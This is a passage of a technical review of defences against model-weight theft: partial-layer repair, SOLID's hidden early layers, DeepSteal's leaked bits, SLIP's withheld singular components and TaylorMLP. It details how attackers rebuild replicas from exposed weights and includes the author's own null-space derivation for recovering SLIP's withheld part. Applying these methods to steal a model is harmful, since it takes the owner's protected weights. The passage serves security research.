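$$\min_M \left\| X_{\text{before}} M - (X_{\text{after}} - X_{\text{before}}) \right\|^2.$$

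A matrix of 16.8 million numbers replaced seven layers of LLaMA-3.1-8B, which held about 1.5 billion weights. Average accuracy on nine multiple-choice tests was 67.8% for the original model, 42.6% with the seven layers removed and 60.0% with the matrix in their place. Random guessing would score about 36%. Removing the layers raised perplexity from 8.5 to 2,398, and adding the matrix lowered it to 27.8. Using 128 passages instead of 32 barely changed the accuracy, which suggests that the limit is the single matrix rather than the amount of data.

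The method worked less well on Qwen3-14B. With 13 of its 40 layers missing, the repair raised accuracy by only two points, to 44.8%.

| Model and missing parts | Measure | Original | Before repair | Repaired using the original | Repaired without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b, 14 of 32 MLPs | Perplexity | 3.0 | 2,171 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Llama2-7b, 20 of 32 MLPs | Perplexity | 3.0 | 92,604 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
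| Llama2-7b, 24 of 32 MLPs | Perplexity | 3.0 | 318,430 | 3.7 | 6.8 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, 7 of 32 layers | Accuracy | 67.8% | 42.6% | 60.0% | Not tested |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, 11 of 32 layers | Accuracy | 67.8% | 44.7% | 53.9% | Not tested |
| Qwen3-14B, 13 of 40 layers | Accuracy | 71.2% | 42.7% | 44.8% | Not tested |
| Qwen3-14B, 15 of 40 layers | Accuracy | 71.2% | 39.0% | 43.6% | Not tested |

The Llama2 perplexities before repair are for copied MLPs. Oddly, repair without the original worked better for 20 missing MLPs than for 14, but the model with more missing MLPs also had more corrections to train. The original matters more when training data is scarce. With a tenth of the examples and 24 missing MLPs, perplexity was 4.5 with the first stage and 14.8 without it.

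Yun and colleagues say their method requires access to the original model. An engineer shrinking a model has that access. A thief who has all the layers before a gap can compute $X_{\text{before}}$, but not $X_{\text{after}}$. When several organisations each run part of a model, the operator before a missing block sends the block's inputs, and the operator after it receives the block's outputs. If the two operators pool their records, they can fit the matrix without seeing the block's weights.

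### What half of the layers is worth

The case in the table closest to half a model is Llama2-7b without 24 of its MLPs, which contain about 3.2 billion weights, or 48% of the total. Someone with the other 52% and no access to the original could reach a perplexity of 6.8 on familiar text, compared with 3.0 for the complete model. But they would have all 32 attention parts, while someone with 16 complete layers would have only 16.

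The results also depend on which layers are missing. Yun and colleagues used three published methods to choose which seven layers to remove from LLaMA-3.1-8B. Before any repair, accuracy was 42.6%, 49.7% and 57.1%, and perplexity was 2,398, 18.6 and 67. All three methods try to pick the layers whose removal does the least damage. An owner who wants to protect a model would withhold the most important layers, so a thief should expect worse results than these.

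Wang and colleagues set one MLP at a time to zero in Llama2-7b and found that layers 5 to 15 and the last two mattered for every task. Between layers 16 and 30, nearly all the MLPs affected scores on reasoning tests, but only a few affected scores on knowledge tests. Replacing 20 MLPs mostly from the front of the model led to slightly higher perplexity after repair (3.8) than replacing 20 mostly from the back (3.5).

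If an owner splits a 32-layer model between two holders by giving each alternate layers, both have a damaged version of the whole model with gaps one layer wide. Narrow gaps seem to do less harm. Removing 14 alternate MLPs from Llama2-7b raised the perplexity to 28.3, while removing 14 consecutive ones raised it to 87.6. After training, the perplexities were much closer, at 3.8 and 4.1 respectively.

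If the owner instead cuts the model in the middle, the first half is probably worth more. The holder of layers 1 to 16 has the important layers 5 to 15 and can process text up to the cut, but has to train a new way to turn the activations into words. The holder of layers 17 to 32 has the last two layers, but would have to train a new first half to produce the activations that layer 17 takes as input.

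In either arrangement, a holder knows roughly how large the missing weights are but almost nothing about their individual values. The shard is useful because it gives training a head start. Access to the complete model's answers would help further, because the holder could train replacement weights to reproduce those answers. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Yun and colleagues tested someone who had half of the complete layers and only public text to train on, so the size of the head start in that case is unknown.

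## A language model with a few hidden layers

A hospital might want to run and fine-tune a language model on its own computers, so that patient records never leave the building. The model's owner then has to hand over most of the weights. *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment* (Huang, Li et al., 2025) proposes a scheme called SOLID, in which the owner keeps only the first one or two layers in secure hardware. An attacker on the premises can copy all the other layers, query the complete model and read the activations that the secured layers output. In the paper's tests, an attacker with this access could not build a replica that did better than guessing.

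The idea dates from 2024. *Enhancing the Resilience of LLMs Against Grey-Box Extractions* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced EX-Priv, which also hides early layers, and reported that hiding one layer of Llama2-7B protected it about as well as hiding all 32. *Archilles’ Heel in Semi-open LLMs* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) called a version of the method SCARA. All of this work comes from the same group, and nobody else appears to have published a replication.

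### Training a replacement

The attacker sends the model 51,000 prompts and records what comes back. Half of the prompts are general instructions and half are practice questions for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The attacker then fills the hidden layers with random weights and trains in one of three ways:

1. FT-all trains the whole model on the recorded answers, including the layers that the attacker copied.
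2. FT-closed trains only the replacement layers and leaves the copied ones unchanged.
3. SEM trains the replacement to reproduce the activations that the hidden layers pass on.

Huang and colleagues attacked five models with 1.3 to 70 billion weights and gave the replicas 16 tests of common sense, reading, knowledge, programming, mathematics and general ability. For each set of hidden layers $I$, they divide the replica's score by the original's:

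$$R(I) = \frac{\text{average score of the replica}}{\text{average score of the original}}.$$

A replica that has learned nothing usually has a ratio above zero, because it can get multiple-choice questions right by guessing. PIQA, a test of everyday physics, offers two answers to each question, so guessing gets 50% right. Llama2-70B gets 80.7% right, so a replica that guesses has a ratio of 62%. Guessing earns nothing on questions without multiple choice, and averaged over all the tests, it gives a replica of Llama2-70B a ratio of about 23%. The figure is higher for weak models. A replica of OPT-350M, a small model that often does little better than chance, had a ratio of 61% when trained entirely from random weights.

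The table shows the average ratios for FT-all. The last column, calculated from the original models' scores, is for a replica that guesses on every multiple-choice question and fails all the others.

| Model | Layers hidden by SOLID | SOLID | All layers hidden | Last layer hidden | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-70B | First 2 of 80 | 21.9% | 22.8% | 77.9% | 23.0% |
| Llama2-7B | First 1 of 32 | 25.3% | 25.9% | 86.5% | 25.7% |
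| Mistral-7B | First 1 of 32 | 22.5% | 22.8% | 73.7% | 23.3% |
| Phi-2 | First 2 of 32 | 23.9% | 22.4% | 88.9% | 23.2% |

The other two attacks gave almost the same results on Llama2-70B, with ratios of about 22% for SOLID and 77 to 78% for a hidden last layer. An earlier proposal, which leaves the first six layers readable and hides the rest, scored 21.8% against FT-all. It hides 92.5% of the weights, while SOLID hides 2.5%.

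Huang and colleagues also compared hiding the first two layers of Llama2-70B with hiding the last two. These are the replicas' scores on some of the tests:

| Test | Guessing | Original | Last two hidden | First two hidden | All hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA (two choices) | 50% | 80.7% | 79.1% | 50.5% | 50.8% |
| MMLU (four choices) | 25% | 63.1% | 63.6% | 23.2% | 23.0% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0% | 73.5% | 52.7% | 0% | 0% |
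| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0% | 53.2% | 27.8% | 0% | 0% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0% | 25.0% | 13.4% | 0% | 0% |

With the last two layers hidden, the average ratio was 74.9%, but the replica lost almost half of the original's ability in mathematics and programming. Hiding the end of a model is still a poor defence. Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker can also sometimes recover a final layer from a model's outputs without any training.

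Hiding the first layers only slightly reduces the performance legitimate customers get from fine-tuning. After fine-tuning for mathematics, Llama2-70B scored 64.1% with no layers hidden, 62.5% with the last two hidden and 62.4% with the first two hidden.

However, the comparison with hiding every layer makes SOLID look better than it should. When all the layers are hidden, the study's attacker knows only the architecture and trains a 70-billion-weight model from random weights on 51,000 examples. A sensible attacker without any of the weights would fine-tune another public model on the recorded answers and easily beat chance. A realistic black-box baseline is therefore much higher than the study's. Against that baseline, the stolen layers gave no advantage to an attacker who used them this way, but a better attack might get more out of them.

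### Which layer to hide

In Llama2-7B, hiding any tested layer before about the 14th kept the replica's performance near chance. Hiding a later layer gave less protection the closer it was to the end.

| Hidden layer of Llama2-7B | HellaSwag (four choices) | MMLU (four choices) | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 25.6% | 24.3% | 0% | 0% |
| 17th | 31.4% | 43.2% | 0.3% | 0% |
| 21st | 45.6% | 49.4% | 4.9% | 0% |
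| 25th | 62.7% | 49.7% | 15.7% | 0.8% |
| 31st | 72.9% | 50.6% | 42.3% | 15.8% |
| None (original) | 75.5% | 45.8% | 57.2% | 20.2% |

Different abilities come back at different points. With the 17th layer hidden, the replica is nearly as good as the original on MMLU but can't answer general knowledge questions or solve mathematical problems. Some replicas score higher than the original on MMLU, probably because half of the attack set consists of similar exam questions.

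Other models behave differently, so an owner can't assume that the first layer is the right one to hide. In Mistral-7B, Huang and colleagues place the change at the 24th layer. In Phi-2, only the first two layers offer much protection. The replica scores 54.2% on PIQA if they are hidden and 72.9% if the third and fourth are hidden instead, compared with 79.3% for the original. In OPT-350M, hiding the middle layers worked best, but the replica still reached 81% of the original's average score, where guessing gives 61%.

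### The transition-layer theorem

Huang and colleagues support their choice with a theorem about a simplified language model. Let each row of the matrix $X_i$ contain the activations for one token. Each layer computes

$$X_{i+1} = X_i + A_i X_i, \qquad A_i = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{X_i Q_i (X_i K_i)^\top}{\sqrt{d_Q}\,\|X_i\|^2}\right),$$

where $Q_i$ and $K_i$ are the layer's weights and $d_Q$ is their width. The rows of $A_i$ are positive and add up to one, so $A_i X_i$ replaces each token's activations with a weighted average over all the tokens.

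If every token has the same activations, averaging changes nothing, so adding the average to the original doubles them. Averaging shrinks the differences between tokens. If it shrinks them to at most a fraction $\beta$ of their size, each layer multiplies them by at most $1 + \beta$, which is less than two. The part that all tokens share can therefore outgrow the differences until the model can no longer distinguish one word from another.

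The theorem says that replacing an early layer causes this collapse. Suppose that the model has $L$ layers and the attacker replaces the one at position $\alpha L$. The critical position is

$$\alpha^* = \log_2 \frac{2}{1+\beta}.$$

If $\alpha < \alpha^*$, then for almost all replacement weights each column $p$ of the output $\hat f(X)$ points in the same direction as a list of ones:

$$\lim_{L \to \infty} \left\| \frac{\hat f(X)[p]}{\|\hat f(X)[p]\|} - \frac{\mathbf{1}}{\sqrt n} \right\| = 0,$$

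where $n$ is the number of tokens. If $\alpha > \alpha^*$, there are models and inputs for which no replacement causes the collapse. With $\beta = 0.5$, for example, $\alpha^*$ is 0.415, which corresponds to about the 13th layer of 32. An error that the tokens share doubles in every layer after the replacement, so an early error has more time to drown out the differences.

Real models have a limited number of layers, so the attacker's replacement has to be good but not perfect. With $\beta = 0.5$ and the first of 32 layers replaced, a shared error can outgrow the differences by a factor of $(2/1.5)^{31}$, or about 7,500, if the differences grow as fast as they can. An error that starts at one millionth of the size of the differences then ends below 1% of their size.

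The simplified layers also omit the MLP, which holds about two thirds of the weights in a layer of Llama2-7B and could increase the differences again. The theorem covers only the case where one layer is hidden and all the others stay unchanged. However, SOLID sometimes hides two layers, and FT-all lets the copied layers adapt to the replacement.

"Almost all" means that weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution have no chance of being among the exceptions. But an attacker would use training to search for weights that work, and if the original model works, its own weights must be among the exceptions.

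The proof also has a gap. It relies on the claim that the sum of the activations over all tokens exactly doubles in every layer. This is true if $A_i$ is symmetric, but attention usually isn't. Suppose two tokens have activations 1 and 0. If the first token gives 80% of its attention to itself and the second divides its attention equally, the layer adds 0.8 and 0.5, so the sum rises from 1 to 2.3 instead of 2. And if the sum did always double, a sum of zero would stay zero under any replacement, so the replacement couldn't affect whether the model collapsed. The theorem offers an intuition for why early layers might matter, but the evidence that they do has to come from the experiments.

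### How SOLID decides how much to hide

An owner wants to hide as few layers as possible without making the replica noticeably better than if everything were hidden. Huang and colleagues write this as

$$R(I) \le (1 + \varepsilon)\,R(\text{all layers}),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance. Checking the condition directly would mean carrying out the whole attack for every possible choice of layers. SOLID instead fills the hidden layers with random weights and measures how badly the model predicts about 1,500 texts before any training. It looks for the smallest group of early layers that makes this loss about as high as hiding the entire model does.

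Llama2-7B has a loss of 11.11 with the first layer hidden, 3.06 with the 31st layer hidden and 11.19 with everything hidden. Giving all 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary the same probability would produce a loss of 10.4, so one random layer at the start makes the model's predictions worse than uniform guessing. Across positions in Llama2-7B, the starting loss and the replica's final score had a correlation of −0.98, compared with −0.33 in OPT-350M.

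The starting loss measures how badly a missing layer damages the model, not how hard the damage is to repair. A loss of 11.11 corresponds to a perplexity of about 67,000. The stitched-together model of Long and colleagues started about as badly, yet its weights still gave training a head start. Wang and colleagues started from an even higher perplexity after copying 20 MLPs of Llama2-7b, and repaired most of the damage with about 50,000 training examples and no access to the original. Their result doesn't contradict SOLID's, because they kept the first layer intact, but it shows that a model can recover quickly from a very high loss.

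### What half a million samples can show

Huang and colleagues also tried larger attack sets on Llama2-7B. With the first layer hidden, the average ratio was 25.3% for 51,000 samples and 25.8% for 500,000. With the last layer hidden, it rose from 86.5% to 96.9%. They conclude that an attacker can't easily defeat SOLID by collecting more data.

These attack sets are small compared with the data used to train language models. Each sample has at most 512 tokens, so half a million samples contain at most 256 million tokens. Llama2's original training used 2 trillion, about 7,800 times as many. A customer who has the model on site could collect far more than the study did, since 256 million tokens take about 14 hours at 5,000 tokens per second.

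A ratio that stays at chance is also weak evidence about what would happen with more data. An attacker who knows only the architecture scores at chance with 51,000 samples too, but could train a good model with enough data and computing power, as the owner did. The test therefore can't distinguish a hidden layer that takes a few million samples to replace from one that would take as much training as the entire model. Measuring the head start would require training until the replica works and comparing the compute used with that of training from scratch.

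The attacks seem to have failed because of how they trained the replacement, not for lack of information. In SEM, each token gives the attacker 4,096 numbers from the hidden layer of Llama2-7B. Even if the samples averaged only 50 tokens, 51,000 of them would provide about 10 billion numbers, about 50 times as many as the layer's roughly 200 million weights. The attacker therefore has plenty of equations for the weights, though they may be hard to solve because they are non-linear and many of them overlap.

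Huang and colleagues also varied how much of the first layer was hidden. With about 160 million of its weights hidden, or about four fifths of the layer, the replica scored 67.1% on PIQA and 51.3% on HellaSwag. With the whole layer hidden, it scored 49.4% and 25.7%, which is about chance. This sharp drop suggests that training either starts to make progress or never does, and that a better starting point could determine which happens.

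The training settings may have contributed. FT-all used a learning rate of 0.00002, which is normal for adjusting a finished model but low for training a layer from random weights. Five passes through 51,000 samples amount to about 2,000 steps. With a learning rate that falls over time, a weight can move by about 0.02 at most, which is roughly the size of a typical random starting value. SEM used a higher rate and 30 passes but also failed, so the low rate can't be the whole explanation.

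An attacker has other options that the study did not test. The study used Llama2-7B-chat, which has a public base model whose first layer would be a much better starting point than random numbers. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) studied a different defence, which alters a model's answers to make them less useful for training. They found that whether the defence counts as effective depends on the attacker's assumed number of queries, amount of data and way of using the service, and they recommend that researchers specify all three. Further training after the attack can also change whether a defence counts as effective. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* found this for copies trained on a model's written-out reasoning. Reinforcement learning would probably help more when the last layer is hidden,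 because it has no successes to reward in a replica that never solves a problem.

Nobody appears to have published an attack on SOLID. The closest attack is by Folkerts and Tsoutsos (2024), on language models that run partly on encrypted data. Computing on encrypted data is so slow that the server runs only one secret attention layer, while the user runs the rest of the model. The user sees that layer's output and can extract the layer. An attention layer alone is simpler than the complete layers that SOLID hides, so the attack may not work on SOLID. But SOLID also lets the user see the hidden part's output, and the study tried only one way of exploiting it.

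## A slice of every weight exposed or withheld

With SOLID, each layer is either fully readable or fully hidden. An owner can also split every matrix into two parts, so that an attacker knows something about each weight but not its value. A leak that reveals only a few bits of each weight has a similar effect.

### Leaked leading bits

Rakin, Chowdhuryy and colleagues (2021), in *DeepSteal*, built copies of image classifiers from bits that leaked from a computer's memory. The classifiers stored each weight as an 8-bit whole number from −128 to 127. The bits came from scattered positions, but after enough rounds of the attack the researchers had recovered the first bit of about 90% of the weights in a ResNet-18, a classifier with 11 million weights. They had recovered all eight bits for 55 to 63% of the weights, depending on the layer.

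The first bit gives the sign of a weight, and each further bit halves the range of possible values. The number 37, for example, has the bits 00100101:

| Leading bits known | Possible values | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 127 | 63.5 |
| 00 | 0 to 63 | 31.5 |
| 001 | 32 to 63 | 47.5 |
| 0010 | 32 to 47 | 39.5 |
| All eight | 37 | 37 |

The least significant bits are much less useful. An attacker who knows only that the last bit is 1 can tell only that the weight is odd, which leaves 128 candidates spread over the whole range. Rakin and colleagues therefore used a bit only if they also had every bit before it.

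Their attacker knows the architecture and has 4,096 labelled images, about 8% of the original training set, but can't query the victim. The attacker trains a substitute as follows:

1. Weights with all eight bits known stay fixed at their true values.
2. Weights with only some leading bits known start at the midpoint of their range. Training pulls them towards the midpoint and moves them back if they leave the range.
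3. Weights without a known first bit start at random values and train in the usual way.

The pull comes from a penalty that the attacker adds to the training loss:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} + \lambda \sum_{l} \left\| W_l - W_l^{\text{mid}} \right\|.$$

Here $W_l^{\text{mid}}$ contains the midpoints for layer $l$, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. The last training steps use neither the penalty nor the limits, so that the weights can settle.

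The table shows the results on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Each cell gives the substitute's accuracy, followed by how often it agreed with the victim.

| Victim | Victim's accuracy | No leaked bits | First bits only | All usable bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 93.2% | 72.7% / 73.6% | 88.7% / 90.6% | 89.2% / 90.6% |
| ResNet-34 | 93.1% | 72.6% / 73.2% | 89.4% / 90.6% | 88.0% / 89.2% |
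| VGG-11 | 90.0% | 70.9% / 71.5% | 79.8% / 80.4% | 84.7% / 86.6% |

Leaking the first bits, which make up about 11.5% of all the bits in ResNet-18, closed 78% of the gap between the victim and the substitute built without a leak. For VGG-11, which has 132 million weights, it closed 47%.

Signs are so useful because an attacker can't work them out from the other weights. If the weights in a layer follow a bell curve around zero, an attacker who knows a weight's sign can guess 0.8 standard deviations from zero in the right direction, instead of guessing zero. This reduces the average squared error by 64%.

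ResNet-34 did slightly worse with more bits, although correct information can't hurt an attacker who uses it well. The midpoints may partly explain this. If the standard deviation of the stored weights is 30, a positive weight is about 24 on average, so a midpoint of 63.5 is far too high. With a better method, an attacker might learn more from the same leaked bits.

The value of the leak also depends on what the attacker could do without it. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, the leak raised the substitute's accuracy from 32.8% to 59.8%, compared with 69.7% for the victim. On a set of German traffic signs, the substitute reached 98.7% without any leaked bits, so the leak could add little. Rakin and colleagues acknowledge that MixMatch, an existing method for training with few labelled images, was about two percentage points more accurate than their method. They argue that an attacker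 could combine the two.

The leak helped more in making altered images that fool the victim. Images designed to fool a substitute built without leaked bits left the victim ResNet-18 with 62.6% accuracy. With a substitute built using the first bits, accuracy fell to 2.2%, almost as low as when the attacker had all the weights.

Later work, including Qaiss and colleagues' simulated power-consumption attacks, also suggests that a thief needs far less information than a complete checkpoint contains. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* notes that providers commonly serve models at half or a quarter of their original size, and reports that a thief can compress stolen weights much further. Compression differs somewhat from seeing only a slice of every weight, since someone who compresses a model can look at all the weights before deciding which information to keep.

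In the 16-bit format of recent language models, the first nine bits of each weight are its sign and exponent. For a weight of −0.13, they place it between −0.25 and −0.125. Exponents are so predictable that these bits carry only about 3.6 of the 10.6 bits of information in a typical weight. About a third of the information is therefore enough to determine every weight to within a factor of two.

### Withholding the largest components

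An owner who splits a model's matrices can choose which part to expose. *SLIP* (Refael, Hakim and colleagues, 2024) proposes a scheme for running language models on laptops, phones and other devices that the owner doesn't control. A trusted server keeps the most important part of selected matrices, and the device gets the rest.

They use a singular value decomposition and withhold the $k$ largest components:

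$$W = \underbrace{\sum_{j=1}^{k} \sigma_j u_j v_j^\top}_{\text{withheld}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j=k+1}^{n} \sigma_j u_j v_j^\top}_{\text{exposed}}.$$

Each component is a column $u_j$ times a row $v_j^\top$, and the number $\sigma_j$ is its size. The columns are perpendicular to one another, and so are the rows. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the server can store 50 components as

$$50 \times (4{,}096 + 4{,}096 + 1) = 409{,}650$$

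numbers, about 2.4% of the 16.8 million in the matrix. The device gets a full-sized matrix with those components subtracted, so almost every entry differs from the true weight.

Refael and colleagues removed the largest components from one type of matrix in a single block of LLaMA2-7B, Phi-2 and GPT-2 Small. In each model, for at least a few matrix types, removing fewer than ten components raised the perplexity from around 10 to thousands.

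To run the model, the device and the server each multiply their part of the matrix by the activations, and the server adds the results. If the device had the activations from before and after the layer, it could solve for the complete matrix, much as in the two-weight network. The server therefore adds a random mask $r$ to the activations $a$ before sending them. The device returns $W_{\text{exposed}}(a + r)$, and the server subtracts $W_{\text{exposed}}\,r$, which it has computed in advance. Computing $W_{\text{exposed}}\,r$ takes as much work as the multiplication the device does, and the server needs a new mask each time because reused masks leak information.

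Refael and colleagues estimate that the server performs only 1.5% of the operations during a query if the owner splits 70 of 224 matrices. They also estimate that data transfer takes 71 milliseconds, which seems much too low. The activations have to travel in both directions for each of the 70 matrices, so with the 35-millisecond delay they assume per transfer, the waiting alone would take 4.9 seconds.

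### Fine-tuning the exposed part

To test whether an attacker could repair the exposed model, Refael and colleagues split Phi-2 in five ways and fine-tuned each exposed part on Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers. For comparison, they fine-tuned a model with random weights. They used LoRA and made ten passes through the data.

All the exposed models performed at chance before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning restored them more easily when more of the original model was exposed. Refael and colleagues report that splits that left 92 to 97.5% of the computation to the device remained robust against recovery.

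This is a fairly weak test of how much the exposed part helps an attacker. In SLIP's threat model, the attacker can query the complete model without limit, but the tested attack fine-tuned only on a public dataset. It also ignored an important clue about where the missing components lie. As with SOLID, the test doesn't measure how much of a head start the exposed weights give the attacker.

### What the gap reveals

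Take a small matrix with two components, of which the owner withholds the larger one:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 36 & 2 \\ 23 & 36 \end{pmatrix} = \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix} 24 & 18 \\ 32 & 24 \end{pmatrix}}_{\text{withheld}} + \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix} 12 & -16 \\ -9 & 12 \end{pmatrix}}_{\text{exposed}}.$$

Both rows of the exposed matrix are multiples of (3, −4). The withheld rows have to be perpendicular to them, so they must be multiples of (4, 3). Both exposed columns are multiples of (4, −3), so the withheld columns must be multiples of (3, 4). The attacker can conclude that

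$$W_{\text{withheld}} = c \begin{pmatrix} 12 & 9 \\ 16 & 12 \end{pmatrix}$$

and has only to find $c$. A single query to this layer is enough. The input (1, 0) gives the output (36, 23), of which the exposed matrix contributes (12, −9). The withheld matrix therefore contributes (24, 32), and $c$ is 2.

Refael and colleagues noticed this problem for a single component and require the owner to withhold at least two. They calculate that withholding $k$ components of a matrix with $n$ columns leaves $n - k + 1$ unknown numbers. For two components of a 4,096-column matrix, that would be 4,095 unknown numbers, but the same geometry leaves only four.

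To see why, suppose that $W$ is a square matrix of full rank, meaning that all $n$ of its components have a size above zero. The exposed part turns every combination of $v_1, \dots, v_k$ into zero, because every exposed row is perpendicular to them, and it turns no other input into zero. The attacker can compute this set of inputs, called the null space, and knows that the withheld rows lie in it. The null space of the transpose of the exposed part gives the space of the withheld columns in the same way.

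The attacker doesn't know the individual components inside these spaces, but can choose any $k$ perpendicular directions in each. If the columns of $P$ and $Q$ contain these directions, then

$$W_{\text{withheld}} = P M Q^\top$$

for some unknown matrix $M$ with $k$ rows and $k$ columns. With 50 components, $M$ has 2,500 entries. The server stores 409,650 numbers, but the exposed part gives away everything about them except these 2,500.

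The advantage is smaller when a matrix isn't square. The MLP matrices in Llama2-7B have 11,008 rows and 4,096 columns, or the reverse. One of the two null spaces has 6,912 extra dimensions, so $M$ has $6{,}962 \times 50 = 348{,}100$ entries, 46% of the 755,250 numbers the server stores. Rounding the exposed weights would also make the null spaces less exact, though an attacker could compensate by treating a few more directions as unknown.

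Finding $M$ still requires information about the complete model. If the attacker knows the true inputs and outputs of a split 4,096-column square matrix, each token gives 50 equations, and 50 suitable tokens determine all 2,500 entries. SLIP masks these values between two split layers, but it sends unmasked activations to the device whenever the next layer isn't split, so the masks don't protect a single split layer between two ordinary ones. If the owner splits every matrix in a block, as Refael and colleagues suggest, the attacker sees unmasked values only at the edges of the split section and would have to fit several unknown matrices at once, probably by training on the model's answers. This should still be much easier than training a general correction, because each square matrix has only 2,500 unknown numbers.

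All of this is a derivation, not a demonstrated attack. *SLIP-SEC* (Jain, Lokam and colleagues, 2025) gives more rigorous proofs for SLIP but doesn't discuss null spaces. It proves that the masked messages reveal nothing to a device that follows the protocol, and adds a check that almost always catches wrong results. The proofs assume that the exposed part is itself safe to hand over, and the paper describes the singular value split as a heuristic.

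An owner could remove the null space that marks the missing components by adding a random matrix with 50 components to the exposed part and subtracting it from the withheld part. The withheld part would then have up to 100 components instead of 50, so the server would have to store and compute about twice as much. This might not stop other attacks.

### Weights inside a formula

TaylorMLP exposes every weight of some matrices, but multiplied by unknown factors. Anyone can run the released model without a server, though it generates text more slowly than the original. *Taylor Unswift* suggests that the slower generation could deter large-scale unauthorised use.

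The scheme applies to the second half of each MLP, which computes

$$y = \sum_j w_j\, \mathrm{Act}(z_j + b_j) + c.$$

The inputs $z_j$ come from the first half, whose weights remain readable. Act is a fixed non-linear function, and the owner wants to hide $w_j$, $b_j$ and $c$. Near a chosen point $z_0$, a smooth function is approximately a polynomial, and its derivatives at that point give the coefficients. The owner publishes $z_0$ and, for each weight, a series of numbers

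$$\theta_n = w\, \frac{\mathrm{Act}^{(n)}(z_0 + b)}{n!},$$

where $\mathrm{Act}^{(n)}$ is the $n$-th derivative. The zeroth number also includes $c$. A user can add up the terms of the polynomial without knowing $w$ or $b$.

With degree-eight polynomials, Mistral-7B averaged 46.0% accuracy on four tests, compared with 46.1% for the original. When the designers tried to restore the hidden weights by fine-tuning, the average was only 7.8%. They took this as evidence of security, but the restored model scored 12% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. A score that far below chance suggests that the model wasn't giving valid answers, so the result is weak evidence of how well a direct attack on the published numbers would work.

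Yang and colleagues attacked them by dividing one published number by another. Suppose that Act were simply $x^3$, with $w = 2$, $b = 4$ and $z_0 = 1$. The owner would publish

$$\theta_1 = 2 \times 3 \times 5^2 = 150, \qquad \theta_2 = 2 \times \frac{6 \times 5}{2} = 30.$$

The 30 alone doesn't reveal the weight, because it fits both $w = 2$ with $b = 4$ and $w = 10$ with $b = 0$. But the weight cancels in the ratio of the two numbers. For this function $\theta_1/\theta_2$ equals $z_0 + b$, so the attacker gets $z_0 + b = 5$ and therefore $b = 4$. Dividing 150 by $3 \times 5^2$ then gives $w = 2$.

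The same cancellation works for the functions in real language models:

$$\frac{n!\,\theta_n}{m!\,\theta_m} = \frac{\mathrm{Act}^{(n)}(z_0 + b)}{\mathrm{Act}^{(m)}(z_0 + b)}.$$

The attacker knows the left-hand side and the function on the right, and can search numerically for the value of $b$ that makes them equal. The attacker also has far more information than needed, because all the weights leaving one neuron share the same $b$. In a layer with 4,096 outputs, the first eight derivatives give 32,768 published numbers for each neuron, which depend on only 4,096 weights and one $b$.

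Yang and colleagues tested the attack on six models with 125 million to 13 billion weights. In each model, they recovered at least 99.76% of the hidden weights to within 1% of the true value. For Llama2-7B, they recovered all 1.44 billion hidden weights in about five minutes on a desktop processor, at an estimated cost of 13 cents. The attack on the largest model took under ten minutes. The few failures came from ratios that the computer couldn't calculate precisely enough. The attack needed no training data or queries to the original model.

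### What a secure release would have to guarantee

TaylorMLP's designers tested whether fine-tuning could restore the model, but did not define what it would mean for the release to be secure. Yang and colleagues propose three definitions, each framed as a game in which the owner trains a model and publishes a transformed version, and an attacker with limited computing resources tries to win.

| Game | The attacker receives | The attacker wins by |
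|---|---|---|
| Weight recovery | The released version | Producing weights close to the original ones |
| Efficient inference | The released version and an input | Producing the same output with less computation than the released version needs |
| Indistinguishability | The released version and two models trained on the same data | Identifying which of the two models the owner released |

In the first two games, a scheme is secure if every efficient attacker has only a negligible chance of winning. In the third, an attacker can win half the time by guessing, so the definition instead limits the advantage

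$$2\left|\Pr[\text{attacker wins}] - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|.$$

An attacker who can recover the weights can usually win the other games too. In the third game, the attacker compares the recovered weights with the two candidates. In the second, the attacker runs the recovered model instead of the slower released version. The proof for the second game assumes that recovering the weights and running the recovered model once takes less computation than running the released version once. A five-minute recovery may not meet this condition for a single short answer, but the attacker needs to recover the weights only once and can then run the faster model indefinitely.

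Each definition has problems as a standard for future schemes. The first does not cover attackers who recover a rescaled version of the model, such as (6, 1) instead of (2, 3). In the second, Yang and colleagues count ordinary compression as a valid attack if it makes the released model faster, so a scheme would have to prevent a technique that already works on most models.

A useful release probably can't satisfy the third definition. The released model has to give the same answers as the original, so an attacker can run it and both candidates on the same inputs and compare the answers. If the two candidates disagree as often as the separately trained classifiers of Jagielski and colleagues did, 100 inputs would almost certainly include one on which they differ. The definition can exclude this attack only by limiting the attacker to less computation than the comparison requires.

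Cryptographers avoid this problem by considering only pairs of programs that compute the same function. Some methods for disguising programs offer this kind of guarantee, but they are far too slow for neural networks. Refael and colleagues cite an estimate for a program that only checks whether 32 bits are all 1. Disguising it took 23.5 minutes, the result filled 11.6 GB, and each run took 77 seconds.

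Jain and colleagues define safety by comparison with the black-box baseline instead. A split is safe if, whenever an attacker with the exposed part and queries can build a good approximation of the model, another attacker can do about as well with queries alone. They measure a copy's quality by its average error on the task, or risk, and call it an $\epsilon$-approximation if

$$\text{risk(copy)} \le (1 + \epsilon) \times \text{risk(original)}.$$

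This definition covers functional recovery, which Yang and colleagues' first game doesn't. But it limits the attackers' computing time only loosely, letting it grow as any fixed power of the number of weights. If queries alone were enough to train an equivalent model within that limit, even releasing every weight would count as safe, because the definition doesn't account for the computation that the released weights save. Jain and colleagues mention a more practical standard in a footnote, where an attack counts as efficient if it takes significantly less computation than retraining the model from scratch.

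## Some layers in an enclave when the base model is public

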